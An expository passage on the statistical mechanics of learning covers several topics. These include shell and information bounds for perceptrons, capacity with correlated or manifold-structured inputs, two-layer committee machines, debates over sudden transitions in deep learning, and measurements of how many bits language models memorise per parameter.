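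The shell bound turns the counts from the annealed calculation into an upper bound on the error at every load. For binary weights and Gaussian inputs, the bound is 50% at a load of 1 and 33% at 1.39. It reaches about 25% just before it drops to zero at 1.448, where the ordinary union bound is still 38%. With 10,000 weights, the shell bound guarantees zero error after about 14,500 patterns. The union bound takes about a million, because it must fall below 0.6%, the error of a student with one wrong weight.

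The two curves also meet at a smaller error, and below that error the teacher is almost certainly the only student that fits. At a load of 1, any wrong student that fits therefore has an error between about 8.5% and 50%.

### Why learning curves have different shapes

The curve −α ln(1−ε) is close to a straight line through the origin with slope α. As the load grows, the line steepens and its rightmost crossing with s(ε) moves to smaller errors. If s(ε) has a single hump, the crossing moves left over the hump until the line no longer touches it, and the bound then falls suddenly. Two humps can produce two sudden falls, but a small hump between two larger ones may have no effect, because the line can already be above the small hump when it rises above the one on the right.

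At large loads, the rate at which the error falls depends on how many students have very small errors. Ignoring constants, the possibilities include these:

| s(ε) for small ε | Bound on the error |
|---|---|
| constant | 1/α |
| √ε | 1/α² |
| ε ln(1/ε) | e^(−α) |
| ε² ln(1/ε) | zero above a finite load |

Binary perceptrons with Gaussian inputs behave as in the last row of the table, because the fraction of wrong weights is proportional to ε² close to the teacher. VC bounds cannot reproduce the different behaviours in the table because they always have the same form.

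Haussler and colleagues' example of logical conjunctions shows that the teacher can matter too. The inputs are N random bits, each 0 or 1, and a student answers "yes" if all the bits in its chosen subset are 1. If the teacher always answers "yes", each example rules out every student that uses a bit that is 0 in that example. About half of the remaining bits drop out each time, so about 1,000 of a million bits remain after ten examples, and a student that uses all of them is almost always wrong. After 30 examples, the chance that any bit remains is only about 0.1%, so the error is almost certainly zero. The union bound guarantees this only after about a million examples. If the teacher always answers "no", the bound on the error falls gradually, roughly as (ln α)/α, where α is now the number of examples divided by ln N.

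The shell bound gives 1.448 for binary weights instead of the typical 1.245 because it does not account for similar students tending to survive or fail together. Knowing the entropy curve s(ε) is not enough to remove this gap. For nearly any such curve, Haussler and colleagues constructed a class of students in which, with at least a constant probability, some student that fits the examples has an error close to the bound. In their class, students with error ε differ from the teacher only within a region containing a fraction 2ε of the inputs. Each example in that region rules out about half of these students, and examples elsewhere rule out none.

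The bound remains useful when noise affects the labels. For a binary teacher with Gaussian noise on its inputs, the bound jumps only if the lowest achievable error is below 2.0%. In Sporre's replica calculation for the equivalent problem of hidden inputs, this threshold is about 3%. In both calculations the excess error shrinks as ((ln α)/α)².

Calculating s(ε) requires knowing the input distribution, which is why Haussler and colleagues called their theory "descriptive rather than prescriptive". The theory also requires finitely many students, which rules out continuous weights. For an infinite class, they suggested selecting a finite number of students so that every student in the class agrees with a selected one on nearly all inputs. A finer selection can come closer to the teacher, but it has more members and therefore a higher entropy.

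Kontorovich and Larsen found another difficulty with bounding each error level separately in an infinite class. If students may misclassify some training patterns, a guarantee for all error levels at once can be weaker than one for a single level by a factor of order √(ln ln P), even with two weights. They believe this is the first proof that the combined guarantee is weaker. The difference is small, however, since √(ln ln P) is only 1.6 for a million patterns.

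### Counting mistakes with information

Another approach bounds the number of mistakes by the information in the labels. Suppose the teacher is drawn from a known distribution, and the solutions that remain split p to 1−p on the next input. The label then carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

bits of information. As before, the probability of a mistake is min(p, 1−p) for Bayes-optimal voting and 2p(1−p) for Gibbs learning. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods*, based their main result on the inequality

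min(p, 1−p) ≤ 2p(1−p) ≤ ½ H(p).

For a split of 90 to 10, the three values are 0.10, 0.18 and 0.23. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most half the number of bits learned for any fixed sequence of inputs, even one that is not random.

With binary weights, the labels can carry at most N bits of information about the teacher, so either learner makes at most N/2 mistakes on average, however many examples it sees. For Gaussian inputs, summing the typical error of Gibbs learning until it drops to zero at 1.245 examples per weight gives about 0.48N mistakes, so the bound is nearly exact.

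The coordinate unit vectors, the hard case for binary weights in worst-case theory, give almost the same total, N/2 mistakes, because the learner has to guess each weight once. Nearly all the mistakes come within the first 1.245N patterns when the inputs are Gaussian, but some unit vectors can be so rare that the mistakes are spread over any length of time. Total information thus determines the number of mistakes fairly well, but the shape of the learning curve depends on the inputs.

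Even the least favourable teacher does not increase the total by much. If a fraction χ of the solutions agrees with a new label, Gibbs learning had a probability of 1−χ of predicting that label wrongly, which is at most −ln χ. The sum of −ln χ over all patterns is at most N ln 2, because the teacher always remains a solution. Gibbs learning therefore makes at most 0.69N mistakes on average, for any binary teacher and any sequence of inputs. More generally, Haussler and colleagues showed that a learner with the wrong beliefs about which teachers are likely incurs an extra loss that depends on how far these beliefs are from the true distribution.

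With continuous weights, new labels can keep adding information indefinitely, but the VC dimension limits how fast it accumulates. The information in P labels is at most the logarithm of the number of possible labellings, which Sauer's lemma bounds by N log₂(eα) bits. At a load of α = 100, the bound allows about 4.0N mistakes for Gibbs learning, whereas the typical errors for Gaussian inputs add up to about 3.1N.

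### Random labels and ground-state energies

The Rademacher complexity also links the two theories. It depends only on the ground-state energy, which is the smallest number of errors a weight vector can make on random labels. Abbara and colleagues used this to turn older replica results into Rademacher bounds, including for committee machines, which are two-layer networks whose output is the majority vote of their hidden units.

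Learning theory also bounds the energy. For binary weights, a standard bound for finite classes limits the complexity to √(2 ln 2/α). At a load of α = 10 this is 0.37, so every binary perceptron gets at least about 31% of the random labels wrong. This result requires no assumption about replica symmetry.

However, even the exact complexity does not give the true learning curve. Two problems with the same complexity can have very different learning curves, because the curve depends on which students fit a teacher's labels.

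### Fixing the inputs before the training set grows

A worst-case curve can fall more slowly than the learning curve for any single input distribution. Suppose a binary perceptron has 1,000 weights and its inputs are the 1,000 standard basis vectors. One input appears 90% of the time, and the other 999 equally share the remaining 10%. With a random teacher, the best possible expected error is about 0.018 after 10,000 patterns. After 100,000 it is about two in a million, because almost every rare input has appeared. But if we make the rare inputs ten times rarer for the larger training set, the error after 100,000 patterns is about 0.0018, a tenth of the error after 10,000 under the original distribution. The 1/α curve joins points from different distributions, and the error for each fixed distribution falls exponentially.

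Learning theorists call a rate universal if it holds for every distribution, with constants that may depend on the distribution. For a fixed number N of binary weights, the universal rate is exponential. There are finitely many students, so if any have nonzero error, there is a smallest nonzero error ε₀. The probability that at least one student with nonzero error fits all P patterns is then at most 2^N (1−ε₀)^P. With continuous weights and log-concave inputs, Balcan and Long's lower bound rules out any rate faster than 1/P.

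Universal rates describe the shape of a curve at very large P, but they do not give the number of patterns needed, because ε₀ can be arbitrarily small. Because they are defined at fixed N, they can also miss a sudden drop that appears only when N and P grow together.

### The argument over assumptions

The main objection to typical-case theory is that nobody can check its assumptions about the inputs. A few thousand patterns are far too few to determine a distribution over hundreds of dimensions, and the theory's results can depend heavily on that distribution. For binary weights, for example, Gaussian inputs and unit vectors give very different results.

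Physicists reply that worst-case bounds are often too loose to describe what a learner does. Risau-Gusman and Gordon (2002) made this argument in *Learning curves for Soft Margin Classifiers*. They also studied whether allowing training errors can improve generalisation, which bounds for students that fit every training pattern cannot settle. A soft-margin classifier may violate the margin on some training patterns, with a penalty weighted by C. If C is fixed, the generalisation error falls only as α^(−2/3). With a squared penalty and the best C at each load, it falls as 0.449/α, compared with 0.5005/α for the maximum-margin student and 0.442/α for Bayes-optimal voting. The soft-margin student with the best C therefore generalises better than the maximum-margin student while misclassifying some training patterns, even though it could fit them all. Simulations with 100 weights supported the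 calculations.

Baum (1989) proposed a compromise in which one adversary chooses the input distribution and another chooses the teacher, but the two cannot communicate. This still allows difficult inputs but excludes cases such as Kontorovich and Larsen's, where the difficulty comes from matching the inputs to the teacher. Balcan and Long's theorem offers another compromise. It assumes only that the input distribution is log-concave with mean zero, which is much weaker than assuming it is Gaussian, and still gives the correct rate for continuous weights.

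For a student that has already been trained, a fresh test set is usually more useful than either theory. If the student makes no mistakes on 10,000 new examples, its error is below 0.05% with 99% confidence, whatever the input distribution. But this test requires another 10,000 labels. With distribution-free bounds, we can work out before collecting any data how many examples will be enough for every input distribution. To predict that the error will suddenly drop to zero, or which of two learning rules with the same guarantee will do better, we need a calculation for a particular input distribution.

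## Do the results hold for structured data and larger networks?

With continuous weights and no margin, the capacity is 2 even when the inputs are strongly correlated, because Cover's count assumes only that the inputs are in general position and the labels are set by coin tosses. Structure matters when the inputs fill only some of the available dimensions, when groups of inputs must share a label, or when the weights are binary. In the two-layer networks whose capacity has been calculated accurately, capacity per weight is 15% to 33% higher than for a single unit. Learning curves can change more, because the error of a two-layer network can drop suddenly even with continuous weights.

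### Biased and correlated inputs

Real inputs often vary in fewer directions than they have components. If they span only a fraction c of the N dimensions, the part of the weight vector perpendicular to them has no effect, and the unit behaves as if it had cN weights. *Perceptron capacity revisited* derives a capacity of 2c with the replica method and finds that it doesn't depend on how unevenly the inputs vary in the directions they span. Simulations with up to 40 weights agreed.

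With binary weights, the correlations do affect capacity, which is predicted to be 0.940 for orthogonal inputs, compared with a proved 0.833 for independent inputs. The prediction is less certain than the proved value because the replica-symmetric solution behind it becomes unstable at a load of 0.810.

Inputs and labels can also be biased, so that the input components have mean m and a fraction (1+m′)/2 of the labels are +1. Berg and Engel (1998), in *A multifractal phase-space analysis of perceptrons with biased patterns*, found that input bias alone leaves the capacity of a continuous perceptron unchanged. If both are biased, capacity rises with the label bias but does not depend on the size of the input bias.

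The reason is that a nonzero input mean gives the unit an adjustable threshold. If the weights add up to M√N, every weighted sum divided by √N shifts by mM, and the unit can use this shift to favour the more common label. Let b be the shift in standard deviations. With the function f from Gardner's capacity formula, the capacity at zero margin is then given by

1/α_c = min over b of { ½(1+m′) f(−b) + ½(1−m′) f(b) }.

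For balanced labels, the best shift is zero and the capacity is 2. The capacity rises to 2.41 when 75% of the labels are +1 and to 3.91 when 90% are. But biased labels carry less information because they are easier to guess. At 90%, the unit stores about 1.8 bits per weight, compared with 2 for balanced labels.

Bias also lowers the student's starting error when a teacher provides the labels. Berg and Engel showed that the student needs very few examples, compared with N, to learn how common each label is. Its error therefore starts at (1−m′²)/2 instead of 1/2. If the teacher outputs +1 for 90% of inputs, the starting error is 18%. At large loads the error still falls as 1/α. Simulations with 200 weights matched the calculated curves well, except for some finite-size effects at strong bias.

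### Random labels on real images

For Gaussian inputs, a general covariance matrix Σ amounts to a change of coordinates. The weighted sum w·ξ has the same distribution as a sum of independent inputs with weights Σ^(1/2)w. If Σ has full rank, each weight vector in one problem corresponds to exactly one in the other. The covariance therefore matters only if the length of the weight vector matters, as it does with a margin or a penalty on large weights.

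Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2022), in *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*, tested this on three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR10 (small photographs). They gave the images random labels, trained linear classifiers and measured the training loss at different loads. With almost no penalty on the weights, the losses were indistinguishable from the theory for independent Gaussian inputs. With a larger penalty, the losses matched the theory for Gaussian inputs with the same covariance as the images. The paper also proves this agreement for certain Gaussian mixtures.

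The main experiments used images that had first been passed through fixed transformations, such as random features. Raw images can lack full rank because some pixels are always zero. The experiments are good evidence that the storage theory applies to real inputs, but they used only random labels, so they don't test the learning curves for real labels.

### When many inputs share a label

Photographs of one dog from different angles should all get the same label. The simplest case of this kind is a pair of patterns at a fixed angle φ, which *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron* studies. If the two labels agree in every pair, a continuous perceptron stores

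4π/(π + 2φ)

patterns per weight. Nearly identical patterns count as one, so the capacity approaches 4 as φ goes to zero. At 60 degrees it is 2.4. If the labels always disagree, φ becomes π−φ and the capacity at 60 degrees is only 1.71. With coin-toss labels, half of the pairs are of each kind. The reciprocals of the two capacities then average to 1/2, which gives Cover's value of 2 again.

Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, extended the calculation to whole objects. An object's manifold is the set of all inputs it can produce, and every point on it must get the same label. If each manifold varies in D directions and coin tosses label the objects, the capacity in objects per weight satisfies

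2/(1+2D) ≤ α_c ≤ 2.

The upper limit applies to single points. At the lower limit, the manifolds extend so far that the weight vector must be perpendicular to all their directions. This uses up PD dimensions, leaving N−PD in which the unit must separate P points, so P = 2(N−PD).

For manifolds of any other size or shape, Chung and colleagues derived the formula

1/α_c = ⟨ min ‖V − T‖² ⟩,

where T is a random Gaussian vector with D+1 components and V runs over the vectors for which every point on the manifold reaches the margin. The average squared distance is thus the correction that each object requires, in the same way that f(κ) measures the correction for a single point. For a ball in many dimensions whose radius R is comparable to the distance of its centre from the origin, the capacity is approximately (1+R²)/(1+R²D). Chung and colleagues defined an effective radius and dimension for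 other shapes, which make this kind of estimate possible for real data.

Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, applied the theory to networks trained to recognise photographs. They treated each layer's responses to images of one class as a manifold. In AlexNet, the manifolds' effective dimension fell from more than 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last feature layer, and their radius fell from over 1.4 at the pixels to 0.8. With these values, the ball formula gives a capacity that rises from about 0.019 to 0.12 objects per neuron.

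The first figure is close to 0.02, the capacity expected if each object were 100 unrelated points, which is about the number of images per class in that analysis. Cohen and colleagues found that capacity rose about tenfold from this baseline by the last layers. The increase is larger than the ball formula gives, perhaps because different objects also became less correlated. The same architecture with random weights showed very little improvement, so the increase comes mainly from training.

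### When the student cannot match the teacher

A student may also be unable to reproduce the teacher's rule, as when a binary student receives only a fraction γ² of the teacher's inputs. Sporre calculated that the error in this case cannot fall below arccos(γ)/π, which is 10% if the student receives 90% of the inputs and 25% if it receives half. Both figures are well above the roughly 3% of flipped labels at which the jump disappears, so the error falls smoothly towards its minimum.

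At γ = 0.05 the labels are almost random for the student, and Sporre found that the student can fit them all only up to a load of 0.83, the storage capacity.

A different kind of mismatch can preserve the jump. Sporre also studied the tree committee machine, a two-layer majority-vote network in which each hidden unit reads its own group of inputs. If the student sees all the inputs to its own hidden units but has only a fraction γ² as many hidden units as the teacher, its error is

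ε = arccos[(2γ/π) arcsin R]/π.

The minimum is again arccos(γ)/π, but now the binary student reaches it at a finite load, however many hidden units it lacks. The jump still occurs because the excess error near R = 1 is again proportional to the square root of the fraction of wrong weights. The mismatch therefore leaves a permanent error, but the student's weights can all become correct.

### Capacity and learning in two-layer networks

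In *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks*, Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi (2025) calculated the capacity of tree committee machines with continuous weights and very many hidden units. Each hidden unit applies an activation function to its weighted sum, and the output is the sign of a fixed combination of the results. Only the N first-layer weights are adjustable, so the capacity per weight is directly comparable to the perceptron's value of 2.

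The solution set of this network is not convex, and the overlaps between solutions take a continuous range of values at high loads. Describing them requires full replica symmetry breaking, the limit of infinitely many steps of Parisi's scheme:

| Activation function | Replica symmetry | One step of breaking | Full breaking | Gain over one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.934 | 2.664 | 2.650 | 33% |
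| Swish | 2.424 | 2.386 | 2.384 | 19% |
| Erf | 2.451 | 2.375 | 2.373 | 19% |
| Tanh | 2.356 | 2.306 | 2.305 | 15% |

ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero, gives the largest gain. One step of symmetry breaking comes within about half a percent of the final value. Annesi and colleagues approximated the full solution with 100 steps and extrapolated to the capacity using an unproved scaling law. They also trained ReLU networks with 100 hidden units by gradient descent, which stopped finding solutions at loads clearly below 2.65. For a single unit with continuous weights, by contrast, efficient algorithms find solutions up to capacity.

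Two-layer networks can also learn differently from a single unit. In *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, Schwarze and Hertz (1993) studied committees in which every hidden unit receives every input. A committee with N inputs and K hidden units has KN weights. The error levels off above zero when the number of examples is proportional to N, but drops discontinuously when the number is proportional to KN, with continuous weights as well as binary ones.

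The plateau occurs because, with few examples, the student can learn the combined direction of the teacher's hidden units but cannot match them individually. A single perceptron whose weights point in this combined direction disagrees with a large committee on arccos(√(2/π))/π, or about 21%, of inputs. To do better, the student has to specialise each of its hidden units to a different hidden unit of the teacher, which requires enough data to determine all KN weights. A perceptron has no hidden units to match, so its error falls smoothly when its weights are continuous.

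### Do sudden transitions explain deep learning?

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues showed that deep networks can fit random labels even with standard regularisation, yet the same networks generalise well when the labels are correct. Martin and Mahoney (2017) argued in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* that the statistical mechanics of the 1990s accounts for this behaviour.

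One model describes a deep network with two quantities, a load and a temperature. Randomising some labels lowers the effective load, because only the unchanged labels carry information about the rule. Stopping training early raises the effective temperature. If too many labels are random, the load falls below a critical value and the network moves abruptly from a state that generalises well to one that fits the training data but generalises badly. Stopping earlier can then restore good generalisation.

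The sudden transitions were calculated for small model networks, including committee machines and a single unit whose output changes sign three times. Their extension to deep networks is an analogy. Martin and Mahoney did not calculate a critical load for a deep network, and they called their account qualitative and warned against broad claims about realistic networks.

Even in the binary perceptron, randomised labels seem to do more than lower the effective load. Flipping 3.1% of the labels at random is like randomising 6.2% of them. If this only lowered the effective load, the jump would move from a load of 1.24 to about 1.32. In Sporre's calculation it moves to 1.83, and it disappears with slightly more noise. The comparison is rough, because Sporre's noise mainly flips labels close to the teacher's plane.

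I think another problem is more serious. A network with N binary weights can fit most random labellings only if there are at most N patterns, but it needs at least N patterns to identify a typical teacher. A jump to zero error like the binary perceptron's therefore happens only after the network can no longer fit most random labellings. Zhang's networks could generalise and fit random labels with the same number of examples.

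The continuous perceptron can fit random labels and also generalise from a teacher's labels without a sudden transition. Just below a load of 2, it can still fit random labels, but when a teacher provides the labels, a randomly chosen solution has an error of only about 24% and the best possible student has 17.5%. This supports Martin and Mahoney's broader point that worst-case bounds are the wrong tool for predicting typical behaviour, but not their explanation in terms of sudden transitions.

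Later results are mixed. Martin and Mahoney cite experiments by Liao and colleagues in which networks with the same training loss had higher test errors if they had first been trained on more heavily corrupted labels. This fits the idea of an effective load but does not establish a sharp transition. Annesi and colleagues concluded that gradient descent favours highly atypical solutions, so learning curves derived for typical solutions may not describe trained networks.

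### How many bits does a language model memorise?

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured the capacity of language models with random data, much as physicists do for the perceptron. The researchers trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on sequences of 64 tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. Each token was drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits and each sequence carried 704. The sequences had no pattern to learn, so a model could predict them better than chance only by memorising them.

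Morris and colleagues calculated how many bits were needed to encode each sequence using a model's predictions, subtracted this from the original 704 bits, and added up the savings over the dataset. They repeated this with larger and larger datasets, training models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters for a million steps. The total rose with the amount of data and then levelled off, and they took its maximum as the model's capacity.

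The capacity was roughly proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 complete sequences. Doubling the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits did not store data. The models stored 0.22 bits per bit of memory at 16-bit precision and 0.12 at 32-bit, compared with 0.83 for the best binary perceptron.

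Morris and colleagues then trained models on real text and found double descent, in which the test loss rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity and fell once the dataset exceeded it. This supports the idea that the amount of data relative to capacity affects generalisation. But these models began to generalise when they could no longer memorise the whole dataset, whereas Zhang's networks generalised even though they could still memorise all their training data.

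Both methods use random data to separate storage from generalisation, then divide the amount stored by the number of adjustable weights, but the resulting values of 3.6 and 2 are not comparable. Gardner's calculation concerns the best possible weights of a single unit and requires every binary label to be correct. Morris and colleagues measured the weights produced by training a network with several layers, and they counted any improvement in predicting a token. Their figure is a lower bound, since a better training method might store more.

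The value also changes with the task and the training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and found 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter, depending on how the line was fitted. The upper figure nearly matches the capacity of the binary perceptron only by coincidence, because the transformer's weights were not restricted to two values.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured how much adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the original language model stays fixed, can memorise. An adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B stored at least 2.00 bits per parameter. For some other models, the measured value on the largest dataset was zero, because no sequence's code length fell below 704 bits within 16,000 training steps. On one model, training still cut the code length of unseen random sequences from 1,068 to about 840 bits. That improvement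 came from learning the overall statistics of random tokens, so the measure correctly did not count it as memorisation.
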